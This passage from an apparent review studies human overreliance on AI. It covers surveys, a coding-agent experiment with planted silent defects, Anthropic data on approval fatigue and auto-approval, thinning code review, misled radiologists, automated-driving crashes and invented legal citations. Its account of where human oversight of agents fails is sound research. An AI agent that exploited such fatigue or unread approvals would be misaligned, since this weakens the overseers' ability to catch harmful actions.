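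| One's own ability to evaluate the output | 0.31 | Up 36% |

If a participant had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower that chance to about 43%, everything else being equal. One more point of confidence in evaluating the output would raise it to about 67%. The evidence is much stronger for the effect of confidence in the AI than for the other two effects. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for confidence in the AI for the particular task.

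These are correlations. Lee and colleagues also did not assess whether the outputs were right, so they could not tell sound reliance from overreliance.

Participants also explained in their own words why they had or had not thought critically. The researchers grouped the answers and counted how many people gave each reason.

| Reason | Participants, of 319 |
|---|---|
| **For thinking critically** | |
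| An error could do harm | 116 |
| To improve the quality of the work | 74 |
| To develop their own skills | 13 |
| **For not doing so, or for finding it hard** | |
| Trust in the tool or reliance on it | 83 |
| Difficulty improving the AI's response | 72 |
| Difficulty judging the AI's response | 58 |
| The task was trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| The output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
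| Checking was not part of their job | 11 |

These reasons cover every term of the checking rule. People who feared harm considered the loss from an error, and people who trusted the tool assumed errors were rare. Those who could not judge the response doubted that checking would help them find errors, and those with no time thought checking would take too long. One sales worker, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, said this left little time to think about what the AI produced. A marketing worker left verification to another part of the team, which is sensible as long as that part knows the output hasn't been checked.

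#### How much the survey says about stakes

Based on participants' written answers, Lee and colleagues suggest that people think less critically about AI output in routine or lower-stakes tasks. Their regression included the type of task (creating something, finding information or getting advice) but not how much harm an error would do. They therefore could not estimate how much more often the same person checks when the stakes are higher. Experiments that vary payment can measure this.

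In their written answers, participants also mix low stakes with other properties of a task, such as simplicity. Their examples of trivial work include social media posts and a summary of meeting minutes, but the summary may matter a great deal if people later disagree about what the meeting decided. Another participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional and gave it no thought because the task was simple.

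The number of people who mention a reason also doesn't show how strongly it affects them. The 116 who mentioned harm may check dangerous work far more carefully than other work, or they may have mentioned it because it is the most respectable reason to give. Participants read examples of critical thinking at the start of the survey to help them recognise it in their own work, and this may have encouraged them to present themselves as careful. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants also confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into thinking critically about it.

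*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from interviews with 12 regular users of AI. Participants said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, when the task did not interest them or when they were confident in the AI. One would not use AI output directly in high-priority work but accepted it readily elsewhere. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job.

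Some of the 12 people had chosen to check less. Others noticed only afterwards that they had done so, including one who became more careful after the AI cited an article that did not exist. People cannot report lapses they never noticed, so surveys and interviews probably overstate how carefully people check.

### Checks that could not find the error

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they knew where the errors were. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a silent defect but passed the automatic tests. In the remaining two, it contained an obvious error that made the tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could not finish a task until the tests passed, but the researchers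 had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

The researchers say that participants easily identified the visible failures. They report no detection rate, but one would mean little because participants who ignored a failed test could not move on to the next task.

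Most of the people who missed a silent defect had made some attempt to check. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Step reached | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| At least one check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| A result that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

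Participants fixed two more defects without following this path, which makes 28.

One task was to add up what each member of a gym-like business owed. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A participant could rerun the example supplied with the task, or ask the agent to check its own code, and still miss the error. Testing a cancelled charge was more thoughtful but would not have revealed it either. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

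In 23 of the tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example. In five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant. In terms of the checking rule, all of these checks took time and had almost no chance of finding the error, although they may have made participants feel more secure.

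#### Why activity is a poor measure of checking

An employer couldn't reliably measure checking by counting the tests people run or the questions they ask the AI. The count would include the participant who reran an example that had already passed, but miss a participant who read the code silently and worked out what could go wrong.

Participants spent about 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement did not distinguish the two kinds of task. Time spent not typing is consistent with reading and thinking, but it is weak evidence by itself, since the person may be looking at a phone.

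Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped them find it, but some of the extra time must have gone to correcting the code and testing it again afterward.

Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did, so practice at delegating to an AI does not seem to teach people to find its mistakes.

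Participants improved after the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. They made at least one extra check on about 92% of tasks in both halves, so they had not started checking more often. Their checks were more often relevant, and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but one participant said that seeing their earlier results had made them suspect a trap. Programmers seldom get such prompt feedback about missed defects at work.

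A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the difference is suggestive at best.

The 39% is not a general rate at which programmers catch AI errors, because it depends on which defects the researchers planted. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Missing a defect also had no consequences, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem worth more effort. Programmers might do better on code that their own customers will use, but they might also do worse, because real programs are much longer and have more places to check for defects.

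### What conversation records leave out

Companies that supply AI tools can observe far more people than any laboratory can, but they usually do not know which outputs were wrong. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI system Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week. It used an AI classifier to mark whether users showed each of 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact or giving an example of what they wanted.

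In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document or a program. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in others. For instance, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points), question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points), or point out missing context (by 5.2 points).

People may take a polished product as a sign that the work is finished. Anthropic also suggests two less worrying explanations. Factual accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app, and users may check the product outside the conversation. For example, a programmer can test code by running it without telling Claude. Counting a message such as "check this again" as evidence of checking could also be misleading, because the request may have no chance of finding the error.

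### Approving every step

An AI agent that can delete files or send messages may do harm before anyone sees a finished product, so designers often make the agent ask permission first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts, and repeated prompting leads over time to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

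Approval fatigue differs from the vigilance decrement, in which a driver watching for hazards can fail to see one at all. People always notice an approval prompt because the agent stops working until they respond, but over time they give less attention to its content. The wait also gives them a reason to hurry.

The acceptance rate does not prove that users are tired or careless. A perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless and useful. Better evidence of fatigue would be that users approve a larger share of harmful requests as the number of prompts grows, while the requests stay much the same.

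Suppose a programmer receives 200 approval requests in a day and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly. Reading them all takes 50 minutes. If 199 of the requests are for things like listing the files in a folder, nearly all of that time is wasted, and the programmer will notice this long before the end of the day. The remaining request may be to delete a customer database. The programmer has to read the requests to tell which ones are harmless, so they can't save time by skipping only the harmless ones.

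Approval prompts can add up quickly for regular users. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. An organisation that adds an approval step after every incident may therefore reduce the attention people give to all the other steps.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Users of Claude Code can also let the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that this was more common among experienced users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

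More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in method. New users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and watch for signs of trouble. The rise in auto-approval could also reflect growing complacency. Users who have seen hundreds of sessions go well may stop examining each action, much as participants in the simulators looked less at automation that had given no trouble. Even then, watching could be safer than approving each step if users had already stopped reading the prompts they approved.

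The extra interruptions suggest that experienced users keep paying some attention to the agent. They are weaker evidence that these users catch mistakes, because someone who interrupts a slow agent may not have looked at its work. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Users had received enough help to go on alone in 7% of cases, and wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%.

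Auto-approval would probably increase interruptions even if people paid no more attention. A user who is asked to approve each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt. With the prompts off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent before it finishes. The 5% and 9% interruption rates do not include refusals at prompts, so experienced users could interrupt more and still step in less often overall.

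Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more human input. The prompts are on by default, so some of the increase in auto-approval may come from people learning how to change the settings. Users who never trusted the agent may also have quit before their 750th session, leaving an experienced group that was more trusting from the start.

Other figures from the same analysis suggest that some of the reduction in oversight was justified. Between August and December, the average number of times Anthropic's employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and its judgement might not have reflected defects that appeared weeks later.

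#### Do users supervise risky work more closely?

Anthropic also measured human involvement using records from customers who build their own products on Claude. People had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Complexity is not the same as stakes, but the pattern shows that people do not always supervise difficult work more closely. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

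Anthropic had Claude estimate the risk of almost a million actions and how independently the agent was acting in each. Few groups of actions scored high on both measures. People may supervise an agent more closely when it could do serious damage, but it is equally possible that risky actions were rare. Anthropic also believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests, so the records can't be used to determine how people behave when a mistake would harm real people.

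#### Data that would settle the question

Suppose two groups of users each complete 1,000 turns with an agent, which makes a serious mistake in 40 of each group's turns. Each group interrupts 90 turns, so both have an interruption rate of 9%. Users in one group watch closely and stop 30 of the 40 mistakes. Users in the other interrupt when they grow impatient, regardless of what the agent is doing, and stop about four by luck.

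To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful and whether the user stopped them before they did damage. They could find this out by reviewing a sample of sessions afterwards, or by planting harmless mistakes for users to catch. They would also need to follow the same people from their first session, so that changes in who uses the tool do not look like changes in behaviour. Finally, they would need to compare users who approve each step with users who auto-approve when both are doing similar tasks.

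Anthropic's interpretation would be right if experienced users who auto-approve still stop as large a share of serious mistakes as they did when they approved every step. If that share falls as the run of good sessions gets longer, users may be growing complacent. Researchers would also have to record each project's stakes, since a programmer who lets more errors through in a throwaway experiment may be using time well.

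### When output grows faster than review

People may also check less because there is more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

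The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The monthly number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its own. Each therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

As the number of pull requests grew, the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%.

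| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People at the company reviewed and commented on more code than before. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

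Reviewers who approve code without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so their silence doesn't prove neglect. AI-written code might also need fewer comments. Still, the figures fit a simple explanation in which reviewers had limited time for detailed reading, used it up, and handled the rest more quickly.

Reviewers do not seem to have checked AI-written code less closely than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those written by AI were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. After the announcement, the AI-written ones received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. These comparisons suggest that review became thinner more because of volume than because of trust in AI.

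Results from open-source projects are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in public AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The share was typically lower for those with such signs, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

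The company also moved much of its checking to AI reviewers, which went from examining about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. These reviewers may catch errors that a hurried person would miss, but they may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. A programmer who sees that an AI has already reviewed a change may feel less need to read it, although He and colleagues did not test this.

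The loss of human review had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not withdraw a larger share of accepted changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review had found little, so the company lost little by dropping it. He and colleagues warn, however, that these measures miss many defects, service failures and problems that make code harder to maintain. They can rule out a sudden collapse in quality more easily than a slow decline.

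If quality turned out to have suffered, what Parasuraman and Riley called the abuse of automation would be partly to blame. The company set a target for how many changes its engineers produced but none for how well anyone understood them, and it counted accepted pull requests whether or not a person had read the code.

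## Why do errors still get through in medicine, driving and law?

The software company could repair a defect after release, but a radiologist who misses a cancer or a driver who hits a pedestrian can't undo the harm. Work with these consequences is still routine for the people who do it, as the breast screening example showed. The woman supervising an Uber test car when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 had completed the same route 73 times before. Lawyers routinely cite earlier cases in court filings, and before AI they seldom needed to ask whether those cases existed.

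High stakes give doctors, drivers and lawyers a reason to check AI output, but don't make checking easier. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and their attention falls when they monitor something for a long time. A doctor may also have patients waiting, and a lawyer may have a filing due that afternoon.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested whether a mistaken AI could mislead radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly benign to probably malignant. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

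| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many ratings right as the inexperienced ones, but even the very experienced got over half wrong. A hospital that compared its radiologists only when the AI was right would see almost no benefit from experience.

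The drop in accuracy overstates the harm from the wrong suggestions. Right suggestions probably helped, so these radiologists might not have reached 80% on their own. The product was also imaginary, and it was wrong on 30% of mammograms after the first ten, often enough that an attentive user might have begun to doubt it. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, treated the two most suspicious categories as one because they lead to similar care for the patient.

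An AI can also mislead by marking something harmless. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings falsely flagged harmless variations in the vessels. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false markings "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

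Experience protected readers completely in this study but only partly in the mammogram study. Thirty readings per group are too few to explain the difference confidently. Perhaps an expert recognises a common variation at once, whereas choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories requires judgement, which a suggestion can more easily influence.

Readers may also change their minds for good reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports a fairly even split in trainees' reasons for revising their mammogram ratings after seeing AI output. Some revised a rating because the AI output drew attention to something they had overlooked, some because they trusted it more than their own first judgement, and the rest for other or unclear reasons. When trainees changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the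 AI. AI output can therefore make some readers more confident without a second look at the image, even if it leads others to re-examine it.

#### Weighing the help against the harm

Radiologists can show strong automation bias and still do better with an AI than without one, if it is right often enough. For a rough calculation from the mammogram results, suppose that very experienced radiologists would rate 75% of mammograms correctly without AI and inexperienced ones 60%. Both figures are invented, because the study compared right AI suggestions with wrong ones. Suppose also that radiologists respond to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, however often the AI errs.

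| | Very experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI (assumed) | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time | 80.5% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is wrong 30% of the time | 71.3% | 61.7% |
| AI error rate above which the AI does net harm | 20% | 33% |

With these figures, the AI misleads inexperienced radiologists more often but also helps them more, so they can benefit from an AI that isn't good enough to help their seniors. A hospital would still need to know which errors the AI introduced, because a few extra missed cancers could outweigh a larger number of correctly dismissed shadows.

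The calculation may also overstate the benefit of accurate systems. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made less effort when they knew their AI was better, and radiologists might similarly catch a smaller share of the errors that a 95% accurate system makes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, accepts that AI can match human readers in breast cancer screening, but notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether a human and an AI will catch each other's mistakes. A human and an AI that each miss 10% of cancers would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but they could miss nearly 10% if the human defers to the AI.

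#### Doctors who consult a language model

A doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis can also get a fluent argument for it. The fluency might make automation bias worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure the harm from bad advice. Physicians who had received AI training could choose to consult a model's recommendations, which contained errors for one group but not the other. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, and the graders did not know which group each physician was in.

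Both groups had a model, so their results can show how much its errors hurt physicians' performance, but not whether physicians do better with the model than without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, tested whether access to a model helps. A hospital needs both answers for the same reason it needs both columns of accuracy figures for mammograms.

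*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) is a newer and larger trial on the same problem. It tested whether a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting them, would reduce uncritical acceptance of AI recommendations. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians each assessed six written cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This is a limited test of complacency, because the physicians had no time to see a long run of good results and no patient could come to harm.

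### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had data from the car's sensors and video of the operator. The sequence below comes from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

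| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
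| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system tracked the woman for more than four seconds without predicting a collision. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the system did predict a collision, it delayed braking for one second because Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It did not alert the operator when that delay began.

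Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic systems should fail obviously. This system was failing for several seconds while the car drove smoothly in its lane, so the operator could have noticed only by watching the road.

#### Where the operator was looking

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put the phone, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She later told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

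The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view. This operator had about one second left when she looked up.

On her first lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Nothing happened, as is usually the case. Even if none of her 73 earlier runs had gone wrong, she could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 4% per run. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. A failure that occurred once in 1,000 runs would have happened about 50 times across the fleet, but most operators with 73 runs would never have seen it.

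The NTSB concluded that the operator's prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". Her conduct fits the definition used here, because she was supervising an experimental system that its developers expected to fail, on a public road where a failure could kill. But watching a show is a choice, unlike the gradual shift of attention in the 1993 simulations. The crash also doesn't show that good experience with the car led her to make that choice. Earlier video of her might have shown whether she watched the road carefully at first and then stopped, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had looked at it.

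#### What the company had removed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

When the operator started training, each car carried two people. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, after a tablet had made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The operator now sometimes had to look away from the road, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she did so for too long.

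Uber also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with these features on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably a best case.

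Cameras in the cars were already filming the operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the company's rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Finding 18 violators with so few checks suggests that the problem went well beyond one person.

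Uber had trained its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. So it had anticipated the kind of situation in which the woman was killed, but relied on one person's attention to deal with it. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called the abuse of automation. An attentive person could have prevented this crash, but it is much harder to still be that attentive on the 74th run.

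### Hands-free driving on motorways

The Tempe operator was paid to watch an experimental car, but ordinary drivers can now buy partial automation, in which the car controls steering and speed while the driver is still responsible for spotting hazards. Ford's version, BlueCruise, also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports on two 2024 crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles.

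In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at nearly 75 mph at night struck a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was looking for a charging station, according to AP's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered away, according to Skores (2026) in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*.

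The NTSB, quoted in Collision Repair Mag, said the driver in the San Antonio crash was distracted, probably by the navigation system, because of overreliance on the automation. It also gave overreliance as a cause of the Philadelphia crash, but that driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone. San Antonio is better evidence about automation because the Philadelphia driver might well have crashed an ordinary car.

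Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This doesn't contradict the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as its makers intended and still fail to stop for a stationary vehicle, which is why the driver has to watch. According to AP, NTSB vice chair Michael Graham was concerned that some systems have difficulty detecting stationary objects and that carmakers mention this only in the owner's manual. A driver could cover thousands of miles of motorway without meeting a stopped car in the lane, and so never learn of the weakness from experience.

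BlueCruise monitors whether drivers are paying attention, but the NTSB found that the monitoring missed glances away from the road. A driver who hears no warning may assume everything is fine, and so rely on one automated system for reminders to watch another.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said that drivers using such systems are much more likely than others to focus on phones or screens. The automation may cause this by making people feel safe, but people who already want to use their phones may also be more likely to switch it on. Two crashes aren't enough to distinguish these explanations or to show whether hands-free driving is more dangerous per mile. Researchers would need to compare similar drivers on similar roads, but Skores reports that federal rules do not require these systems to record data during crashes.

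The NTSB also reports that, in the Philadelphia crash, the driver of a Hyundai ahead of the Ford saw the two stationary cars and swerved around them, but lost control and hit the barriers. Even a driver who notices a hazard at motorway speed may have no safe way to avoid it.

### Invented citations in court

A lawyer checking a citation has far more time than a driver and can often settle the matter by looking up the case. Yet courts keep receiving references to cases that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects rulings about them in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline in 2023. They filed a document containing at least six invented decisions with made-up quotations.

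When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Asking the same tool for the text of an invented case could not show that the case was invented. A proper check was also harder because their legal research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they had defended the false cases after being challenged.

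The programmer Simon Willison wrote about the case at the time and expected the publicity to stop other professionals from making the same mistake. By May 2025, he was calling that expectation naive (Willison, 2025). In June 2026, AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that a judge had fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. The judge wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", but still granted part of the lawyer's motion.

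#### Why sanctions have not stopped them

A fine may be too small to change whether a lawyer checks citations. If a filing cites 20 cases, each takes three minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking them all costs $300. If the only penalty were a $1,000 fine, checking would save money only if the lawyer otherwise had more than a 30% chance of being fined. With a $5,000 fine, the threshold would be 6%. A lawyer's reputation and the client's interests should matter much more than the fine, and Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who file invented cases lose their credibility. But he added that some still win because they were right on the merits.

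The calculation also holds only if the lawyer sees a real chance that a case is invented. A lawyer who is sure the citations are genuine sees almost no chance of a fine, however large. For much the same reason, participants in the film experiments kept answering with confidence while losing money. A sanctioned lawyer can learn from the penalty that the tool invents cases, but other lawyers have to hear about it and believe that their own tool has the same problem.

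People may find it harder to believe that specialist tools make errors. Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of real documents and then writes an answer from what it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of leading legal research tools at 17% to 33%. A lawyer who has heard only about ChatGPT's hallucinations might switch to one of these tools and feel safe.

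Some errors also survive a quick check. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that invented citations were the most common problem in recorded incidents up to December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. A lawyer can look up a case to confirm that it exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. Invented cases may be recorded most often partly because opponents and judges can identify them easily.

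#### What the count measures

Charlotin had identified 206 cases by July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI, an AI vendor, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database has therefore grown by about five cases a day since May.

These figures do not show how often lawyers file invented citations. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and generally only those in which it found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The figures therefore leave out false citations that nobody noticed or that the lawyer quietly withdrew. He told NPR that he suspected there were many more.

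The count also includes people who represent themselves, and they account for most of the US cases, according to a passage Willison quoted in November 2025. They have no professional licence to lose and may not know how to look up a precedent, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how lawyers respond to professional penalties.

The growth in the count also does not show that people are checking less. More people may be using AI, judges and opponents may have become more suspicious, and Charlotin may be hearing about a larger share of rulings. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI, and courts generally do not know that.

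### How the three fields compare

Radiologists, drivers and lawyers can all let an AI's error through, but the obstacles to catching it are different.

| | Reading mammograms | Supervising a car | Citing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rare errors are | Rare in screening, where few women have cancer | Very rare on a familiar route | Common with some tools |
| Verification cost | A skilled second look, which may not settle the question | Constant attention | Minutes to confirm that a case exists, longer to read it |
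| Time available | The image stays on screen, but other patients are waiting | Two to four seconds in Tempe | Often hours or days before filing |
| Feedback on a missed error | Months or years later, if at all | Immediate if there is a crash | When an opponent or judge notices, if anyone does |

The rarity of errors helps explain why people miss them in screening and driving, but not in law. If a tool got 17% of citations wrong and a three-minute search for each citation found nine out of ten of those errors, the search would be worthwhile whenever a missed error did more harm than losing about 20 minutes. Almost any error in a court filing does more harm than that, so lawyers who skip the search are probably either misjudging the tool or leaving their clients and the court to bear the loss.

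Drivers face a different problem, because they can't save their checking for the moment when it matters. A lawyer who forgets to check a citation on Monday can still do it on Tuesday, but a driver's glance at the road, though it takes almost no effort, is useful only in the few seconds when a hazard is visible. The operator in Tempe looked up repeatedly, and the crash still happened.

Radiologists can look at the right image for long enough and still be unsure. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used two years of follow-up to establish which women had been healthy, so a radiologist who accepts a wrong AI suggestion today might wait as long to find out. The study also used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, which makes it practical to measure readers' performance but doesn't reproduce how rare cancer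 is in screening.

Feedback is misleading in all three fields because skipping a check usually has no visible consequence. The Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds and the car kept driving. A lawyer may win a case in which nobody examined the citations, and a radiologist who carelessly accepts the AI's correct judgment that a woman is healthy is still right. A crash or court ruling is very clear feedback, but it usually reaches one person after many others have concluded that not checking is safe.

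### What incidents cannot show

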